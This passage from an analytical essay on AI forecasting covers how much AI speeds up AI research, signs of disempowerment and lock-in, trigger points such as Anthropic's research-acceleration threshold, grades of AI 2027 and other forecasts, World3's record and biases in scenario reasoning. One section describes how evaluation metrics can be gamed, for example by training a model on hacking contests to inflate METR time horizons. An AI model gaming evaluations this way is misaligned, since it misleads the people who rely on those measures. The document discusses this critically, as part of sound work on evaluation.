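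Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than that. If better algorithms normally supply half of AI progress, as in AI 2027, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much work.

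Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times for this step, then raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But she stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed importance of computing power.

OpenAI measures something different, the share of research tasks that its agents finish without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it:

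| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If people had to do the remaining 54 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks at their old speed, research made up of such tasks could go at most 1.9 times as fast, even if the agents did their share instantly. The real limit is higher, because people also use AI on tasks it cannot finish alone. But the rise from 23 to 46 per cent does not by itself mean that research doubled in speed.

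Two other measures have different weaknesses. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code was as good and as concise as before, this implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that doesn't rely on counting code. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it much clearer that the newer model caused the speed-up, but the experiment covered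 only one task.

The speed-up is more useful for telling a slow scenario from early automation than for telling early automation from an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to cause a larger improvement next time, even with fixed computing power. A doubling of speed rules out some strong claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. A better sign of an explosion would be a speed-up that kept growing while a laboratory's computing power stayed the same.

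### Money, work and power

Capability measures leave out much of what distinguishes one future from another. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast company revenues and public opinion, as well as test scores and how much AI speeds up research. Revenue is a useful indicator because customers pay for what they can use. The rapid revenue growth that GO-Science reported in June 2026 is evidence against scenarios with little adoption. But revenue is poor evidence about jobs, because companies may buy AI either to help their staff or to replace them.

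Labour's share of national income is closer to what matters in gradual disempowerment, because it shows how much the economy still pays people for their work. But the share can fall while workers get richer. Suppose the American share starts at 60 per cent, the figure Kulveit and colleagues gave in 2025. If output then rises from 100 to 120 and wages rise 10 per cent, from 60 to 66, labour's share falls to 55 per cent. That would be a sign of relative disempowerment, not absolute. Detecting absolute disempowerment would require tracking what wages can buy, and even rising wages would not be fully reassuring, because in the model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted, wages rise before they collapse. The American labour share was also drifting down long before ChatGPT appeared, so a further small fall would not show that AI was the cause.

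Analysts can measure concentration by adding up the squares of each owner's share of computing power. Four equal owners give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one owner with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each give 0.52. A rising figure would be evidence for Transformation Economy over Open Frontier. In June 2026, GO-Science expected a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI, but it also described China as the leader in open-weight models, so a measure of who owns the best private systems would be incomplete. Owning computing power also differs from holding political power, since an owner may rent its chips to rivals or take orders from a government.

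CFG's yes-or-no question about a binding international safety agreement is easy to answer, but a signed agreement could precede either ending of its Diplomacy scenario, Licensed utopia or Unstable pause. An agreement that let foreign inspectors into data centres would be better evidence of lasting cooperation, because a government that planned to cheat would be less likely to accept it. GO-Science expected global competition to continue, with the United States and China leading separate spheres of influence.

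### Slow recovery as a warning

The indicators so far track particular causes of change. A more general warning sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a dynamical system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks. People could in principle use this sign without knowing the causes.

The two-state equation, dx/dt = x − x³ + h, shows how it works. Near a stable state x*, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 3x*² − 1, so the recovery time, in which the disturbance falls to about 37 per cent of its original size, is

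τ = 1 / (3x*² − 1)

With *h* at zero, the upper state is 1 and the recovery time is 0.5. If *h* falls to −0.3, the upper state moves to about 0.79 and the recovery time rises to about 1.17. At −0.38, just short of the threshold of −0.385, the recovery time is about 5.3. The warning therefore comes late, since recovery takes only 2.3 times as long as at the start when the system is more than three-quarters of the way to the threshold.

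Researchers can rarely disturb a large system on purpose, so they look for signs of slow recovery in its ordinary fluctuations. When a system recovers slowly, the effects of each shock last longer, so successive measurements are more alike and the fluctuations grow. In the two-state equation with small random shocks, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.42 as *h* goes from 0 to −0.3.

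Scheffer, Bascompte, Brock and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that the same signs may appear in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, had already found them before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. The best test was an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake while leaving a nearby lake alone (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

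The method also misses some changes. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, found no such warning before the sudden warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random shocks had probably pushed the climate from one state to another. A large enough shock can do this while recovery is still fast. A rapid change in outside conditions can also tip a system before its recovery visibly slows.

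False alarms have several causes. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues showed in 2013 that slowing can precede gradual change as well as sudden collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point, then selected the runs that had jumped by chance. These runs often contained apparent warnings. Studies that examine only past collapses can therefore make the method look better than it is.

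For AI, the shortage of data may be an even bigger problem. With ten measurements before the change in *h* and ten after it, one unit apart, random variation would easily hide the rise in correlation from 0.14 to 0.42. With a hundred in each period, the difference would be a little over twice its standard error, but if one unit were a year, collecting them would take two centuries. Measuring every day would help little, because precision depends mainly on how long the record lasts. Some phases of AI 2027 last only a few months, and there is only one civilisation to observe, so the same change can't be measured again elsewhere.

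Slow recovery could be a more useful indicator for Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which small harms make society fragile over many years. Power grids, hospitals and online services suffer many small failures, so analysts could check whether recovery from failures of similar size is taking longer. This would be better evidence of fragility than the number of cyberattacks, which could rise even while defences improved.

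### How indicators stop working

Indicators can lose their value just as people come to depend on them. The first problem is saturation. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, slow and fast scenarios both predict a near-perfect score, so the score cannot distinguish between them. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already found that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed older models' results less. As difficult tasks run out, the analyst's small choices affect the results more.

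Longer tasks help, but they are slow to create, expensive to test on people and harder to define. METR (2026) notes that most human projects lasting months require collaboration, whereas the tasks in its set are self-contained. An AI with a measured horizon of three years might therefore be unable to do what a team does in three years.

Measures also change when companies have a reason to improve them. A target for merged code, for example, rewards people for splitting their work into more changes or writing longer programs. Even honest training can distort a result if the test has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. A developer that trained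 its model on such contests could have raised the model's horizon considerably without making it much better at other work.

Staff surveys have different weaknesses. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one in a risk report. It asked the company for larger samples and evidence that would show acceleration earlier.

Secrecy weakens evidence even when nobody distorts it. The stronger sign in the earlier example had a probability of 0.8 under the fast scenario and 0.1 under the slow one, so its absence lowered the estimated probability of the fast scenario from 40 to 13 per cent. If companies keep their best systems private, and outsiders would see the sign only 30 per cent of the time in the fast scenario, its absence lowers the estimate only to 34 per cent. METR had access to private evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what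 METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the main reasons for METR's published conclusion.

Lock-in is especially hard to detect in time, because the clearest evidence that a regime is permanent is how long it has survived. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a new regime is locked in, with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of falling, and a 60 per cent chance that it is an ordinary regime with a 5 per cent annual risk. If it survives for ten years, the chance that it is locked in rises only to 52 per cent. After 50 years the chance is 89 per cent, but by then it may be too late to prevent lock-in.

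People would have to watch for the conditions that make lock-in possible, such as AI replacing the soldiers and police who could refuse orders, or one organisation gaining the power to change the goals of every important AI system. These signs can appear early enough to act on, but they don't prove that lock-in will follow, since a government might automate its police and still lose power later.

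### Agreeing on trigger points in advance

A *trigger point* is an indicator reading at which people have agreed in advance to act. The agreement has to come first because almost any reading has more than one possible explanation, and people who would lose money or power by acting have a reason to choose the reassuring one. A good trigger point specifies the measure, the threshold, who decides whether it has been reached, and the action to take.

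Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, includes a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

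Even this fairly precise rule led to disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

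The disagreement is not surprising when the measurement error is so large. If a company acts only when its best estimate reaches two, and errors are equally likely in either direction, it will fail to act half the time when the true value is exactly two. With errors of about the size that METR's confidence interval implies, the company would have to act at an estimate of about 1.5 to catch 95 per cent of such cases. That would cause more false alarms, since the company would also act half the time when the true value was 1.5. People can weigh missed cases against false alarms more fairly before they know the estimate.

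They also need to decide who takes the measurement. Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. An outside reviewer with a guaranteed right to see the evidence would have less reason to be cautious about such criticism.

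A trigger must also leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare new safeguards and wants them in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year, the government has to start when AI can complete 16-hour tasks. If it waits until AI can complete 80-hour tasks, it will have less than four months.

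## How well these models predict

Researchers have checked a few of these models against events, but only over a small part of the period each one covers. The main AI scenarios are less than three years old, while World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, can be compared with about fifty years of later data. The most important event each model predicts, such as an intelligence explosion or a worldwide collapse, is still in the future.

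### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* stated in April 2025 that its goal was predictive accuracy, and it included many numbers so that people could check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the part of the story set in 2025 and found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace.

They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story appeared. The story had valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third.

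| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast for the coding score was further off than it looks, because the best models already scored 72 per cent when the story appeared and gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points.

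The overall figure depends on how the graders weight the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75 per cent, and the median is 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, and got 58 to 66 per cent. That is sensible, because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing goes into it. But someone using different weights could fairly report a much smaller delay.

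METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds four times in five, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasting team's model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

Most of the qualitative predictions came true. AI agents for everyday errands appeared but few people used them, and coding agents began to change programmers' work while remaining unreliable. Some of the predictions were easy to get right. The AI Futures Project, which produced the story, acknowledges that the story's passages on how companies train their models were already true at publication.

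In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90 per cent that August, partly because progress had been faster and partly because they had dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. AI 2027 had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

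The story did worse on politics. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting more computing power a high priority. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as a miss, although the story was about right that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind. The story's largest error was in how much AI would matter to the public, at least according to the survey the team had chosen to measure this.

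Grading the story by its pace of progress is also generous, because it assumes that the story is right about what happens and wrong only about when. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, an event set in mid-2026 would be expected around the end of that year, so a grader could call the Chinese merger late instead of wrong. Kokotajlo guards against this by first asking whether events are roughly on track or veering off in another direction. That question has no numerical answer, and the story's writers answered it themselves.

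### How other forecasters did

A forecaster's grade is more informative when compared with other forecasters' grades. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Most had been in the field for five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
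|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
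| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests but badly on the last two questions, which concern AI's effects on the world. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The threefold growth that some respondents expected would still have given only about $19 billion from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

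People who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A year of test scores therefore barely helped in choosing between their very different views of the next decade.

Over a slightly longer period, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with his own forecasts and those of several groups. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical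 problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, had a mixed record after two years. Of its eight main predictions, three were on track by mid-2026: the growth of computing power and efficiency, the surge in investment, and models that outperform college graduates at much knowledge work. A fourth, that open-source AI would fade, was wrong, as the best open models were only a few months behind the private ones. The very best systems did stay private, but such a short lead does not support Aschenbrenner's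 conclusion that secrecy would give the United States a lasting advantage. Two predictions, AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, were unresolved. It was too early to grade the remaining two, an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage from superintelligence.

The graded predictions in AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* are mostly about the approach to AGI. They are evidence that the writers understood the trends of 2024 to 2026, but much weaker evidence about who will control a superintelligence, because none of the predictions depended on that.

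### Timelines that lengthened and then shortened

Forecasters' dates for AGI have moved a great deal. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces two AI 2027 authors' median dates for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
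|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland changed his forecast partly because of corrections to the forecasting model, and partly because METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. Very fast progress had also not happened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments that AI might reach an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Time horizons still grew faster than in 2024, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with every 185 days the year before.

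The forecasts reversed direction in 2026 and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to October 2070.

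The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues put this multiplier five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though in August it had been well behind.

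They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when AI would reach the level of a superhuman researcher. Extending recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's November estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, because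 the two figures together imply slower growth than in a typical run that matched only the November estimate.

Nearly all of these methods use data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three methods had also agreed in August, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Yet even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Either the model was wrong or the measurement is too high. METR warns that much of the private evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

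Many other forecasters moved the same way. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further revisions and notes that many people remain sceptical. Many of the revisions were responses to METR's report, so they are not separate confirmations of it.

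Older forecasts mostly erred by being too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. Its median date was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the date forward to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes even 2043 as on the late side. Kokotajlo's own median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020. These large revisions show that a plan which works only if AGI arrives in a particular year depends on an estimate that may soon move by several years. They do not prove that the earlier forecasts were careless, because new evidence ought to change a forecast.

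### Fifty years of The Limits to Growth

World3 has the longest record of any model in this field. Researchers have mostly compared observed data with four of its runs, which use the same equations but different assumptions.

| Run | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out |
| Double resources | Twice the nonrenewable resources | Collapse from pollution |
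| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse, as technology becomes too costly |
| Stabilised world | The same technology and a change in social priorities | Stable population and high welfare |

Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) compared data for 1970–2000 with three of these runs as published in the 1972 book, leaving out the double resources run. Business as usual fitted best, and it still did when Turner added newer data in 2012 and 2014.

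Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared all four runs of a 2004 version of World3 with data up to about 2019. She used ten variables, including two that Turner did not have, human welfare and ecological footprint. For each variable, she checked whether the model's latest value was within 20 per cent of the real value and whether its latest rate of change was within 50 per cent of the real rate. For example, if real output per person had grown by 10 units in five years, a run in which it grew by 14 would pass the second check. She also checked whether the typical error over the whole period was at most 20 per cent of the average real value.

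All four runs came fairly close to the data. Double resources and comprehensive technology fitted best, and stabilised world fitted worst. *Update to limits to growth* (2021), the version in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology*, notes that the run that fitted best in the earlier comparisons was no longer among the top two.

The limits Herrington allowed are reasonable for rough global data, but some of the test was easier than it sounds. Several variables have no direct real-world measure, so she used substitutes, such as carbon dioxide and plastic for pollution. Where the units differed, she scaled the data to equal the model's value in 1990. In those cases, a match can show that the model got the growth since 1990 right, but not the level. The modellers had also recalibrated World3 around 1990 with two decades of extra data, so its fit to earlier years is not a prediction.

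A close match with the data is evidence for one model run over another only if the other would have matched less well. Suppose one quantity grows at 3 per cent a year for ever, while another starts at almost the same rate but levels off at 100 times its original size. After 50 years the first has grown 4.5-fold and the second 4.3-fold, a difference of about 3 per cent, which a test with a 20 per cent tolerance could not detect. After 200 years the first is five times as large as the second.

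World3's runs have the same problem. According to Herrington's summary for the Club of Rome, which commissioned the original book, several variables differ much between runs only after 2020, especially in the "double resources" and "comprehensive technology" runs. The data therefore could not show whether a decline in welfare would be sharp or moderate. The comparison supports the model's account of late twentieth-century growth but hardly tests the collapse, because no run had yet collapsed.

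In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues instead adjusted the model to fit the data. Starting from the double-resources run, they had a computer try 60 values for each of 35 parameters, at first between 50 and 150 per cent of the original value. The program kept the best combination and repeated the search. The new run's total error was 0.272, 18 per cent lower than the 0.332 for business as usual. The run still overshoots and collapses, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

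The improvement was uneven. The errors for industrial output and services fell a great deal, but the error for food rose and the error for human welfare doubled from 0.09 to 0.18. Nebel and colleagues also ranked the scenarios differently from Herrington, with business as usual fitting slightly better than double resources (total errors of 0.332 and 0.347). They compared yearly growth rates for many variables and gave more weight to the better data, so a reasonable change in method was enough to reverse the order of the two scenarios.

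The model still collapsed after recalibration, which is some evidence that the collapse does not depend on exact parameter values. But Nebel and colleagues kept the original equations, so their work cannot settle the dispute with critics such as the economist Robert Solow, who objected that the equations contain no prices to make people use scarce resources more sparingly.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

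Scenarios can also change how probable people think a future is, regardless of its actual probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice at university. 85 per cent of the students rated it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Being both cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

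Professionals make this mistake too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The average answers were 0.14 per cent for the first group and 0.47 per cent for the second. Adding an event cannot make the whole more probable, but the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe. Each person saw only one version, so the inconsistency was between the groups.

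Readers of AI 2027 are in much the same position as the second group. Each explained step makes the next one easier to believe but makes the whole story less likely. Lifland agreed on the AXRP podcast that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought that detailed ones are more useful. Some newspapers took the story as a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. Several then reported that its authors had postponed the date, after comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

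People also tend to judge a possibility more likely when it is divided into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students to estimate the share of deaths in the United States due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 per cent. Naming the parts brought to mind possibilities that people had overlooked. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found the same effect among political experts, whose probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent when they worked through many detailed scenarios. The experts most open to different views were more prone to this, although they usually forecast better.

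People make the opposite error with futures that have no story, judging them less likely than they are. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems" and should have raised its share to about 47 per cent, but this group gave it only 14 per cent.

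A set of five AI scenarios could mislead its readers in the same way. The current British set has no scenario in which superintelligence is freely available, so readers may give that outcome too little weight, even though GO-Science never claimed that the set was complete. A partial remedy is to ask readers for all the probabilities at once, including one for "none of these", and require them to add up to 100 per cent. Asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages also helps. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the share of people making the conjunction error fell from 65 to 25 per cent when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each description.

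### Arguments against long-run prediction

The usual argument against detailed stories is that each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Defenders often reply that the steps are correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each step has a 99 per cent chance of happening; if not, each has an 81 per cent chance. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.81¹⁰, or about 51 per cent. This reply works only if each 90 per cent figure is the chance of that step without regard to the others. If it is the chance of the step given that all the earlier ones have happened, it already includes the correlation, and 35 per cent is correct.

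Either way, the argument concerns a particular sequence of events, not the outcome it leads to. If the ten steps have a 35 per cent chance of all happening, and there is a 60 per cent chance of reaching the same outcome by some other route if they don't, the outcome has a probability of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.6, or 74 per cent. The arithmetic therefore counts heavily against AI 2027 as an exact sequence of events, but much less against the broader claim that automated research will lead to superintelligence. It does not apply to an attractor claim that names no path, though it does apply to the reasoning behind such a claim if that reasoning needs ten separate assumptions.

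A second objection is that the rules a model assumes may change. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up after 2024 and he did not know whether the faster trend would last. The problem is far worse over centuries. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance of an unforeseen change that makes a model's rules obsolete, the model has an 82 per cent chance of still applying after 20 years, 37 per cent after a century and less than 1 per cent after 500 years.

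This is a serious problem for World3 and the Polycrisis Core Model, which both apply fixed rules. It is less serious for AI 2027, which tries to model how AI changes the pace of research. It does not affect claims that would hold under almost any rules, such as that an extinct species will not recover. People who expect lock-in would dispute the constant 1 per cent, because they think AI could remove many of the causes of unforeseen change. Using the objection against them would assume that they are wrong about this.

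Forecasts about society can also change what people do. In November Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman researcher in 2027 and, in the same article, called for a pause in frontier AI development. If governments responded to the forecast by imposing a pause, the predicted event might not happen. Since August the team has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Such a forecast would still be meaningful after a pause, but nobody could then check it.

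The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that accurate forecasting can be possible even when people react to the forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 60 per cent chance if nobody publishes a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to take precautions that cut the real risk by half a point. A forecast of 60 per cent would reduce the risk to 30 per cent and so be wrong. A forecast of *p* per cent is right if *p* = 60 − 0.5*p*, which gives 40. To calculate this, a forecaster must know how people will react, and reactions to a warning about AI are at least as hard to predict as AI itself. The problem mainly affects forecasts that powerful people read and can act on. A forecast about the thirtieth century has less influence on its own outcome, unless it affects a decision with lasting effects.

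No one alive today can score a prediction about an outcome centuries away, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of 100 unrelated events next year, about 90 should happen, with a standard error of 3, so a forecaster who is right only 75 times is clearly overconfident. A forecast about civilisation in 2500 can be checked against only one outcome, which will come too late to correct any of today's forecasters. People also can't simply rely on forecasters with good short-run records, because in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, forecasters with quite different long-run views did about equally well on short-run questions.

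This objection applies to every model of the far future, but it concerns how confident people can be in the models, not whether they are true. People can still test what a model implies for the near future, or give a method only the data available in 1900 and see how well it predicts the twentieth century. Such tests can reveal a bad method, but they cannot show that a method will work for a world with superintelligence, which has no historical equivalent.

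### When the destination is easier to predict than the path

Forecasts usually get worse as they look further ahead, but a system with a strong attractor can be an exception. A ball dropped into a bowl bounces unpredictably but still ends up at the bottom. In the two-state equation with no outside pressure, suppose the true starting point is 0.5 and a forecaster thinks it is 0.25. After one unit of time the true value is 0.84 and the forecast is 0.57, so the error has grown from 0.25 to 0.27. After five units both are within 0.001 of 1, so the long-run forecast is much more accurate than the short-run one.

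Near the boundary between two basins, a tiny error about the starting point can make a forecast completely wrong. Long-run prediction is therefore easier than short-run prediction only if the forecaster knows which basin the system is in and is confident that nothing will push it out.

For civilisation, the argument works best for claims that cover many paths and need little knowledge of the starting point. The clearest example is Finnveden and colleagues' claim that civilisation will eventually enter a permanent state of some kind, provided the yearly chance of doing so does not shrink towards zero. Forecasting a specific outcome, such as the Hope attractor or a lasting dictatorship, requires good evidence about where the basins lie, and at present that evidence comes mostly from expert judgement.

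## Testing policies against many futures

A government that distrusts every forecast about AI still has to decide what to do about it. It can assess how well each policy it is considering would work in several different futures, which planners call *stress-testing*. A *robust policy* does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any one of them.

Stress-testing requires less of a model than forecasting does, because the futures only have to be worth preparing for. Preparing for a single expected future can fail even when planners anticipate the right kind of danger. As Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations had not allowed for the spread of disease by people without symptoms, which happened when COVID-19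 arrived instead.

### Three policies in three futures

Suppose a government is choosing among three AI policies and scores how each would turn out if AI progress slowed, continued at its current pace or accelerated sharply. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 8 | 5 | −10 | 14 |
| Flexible rules | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
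| Strict limits now | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

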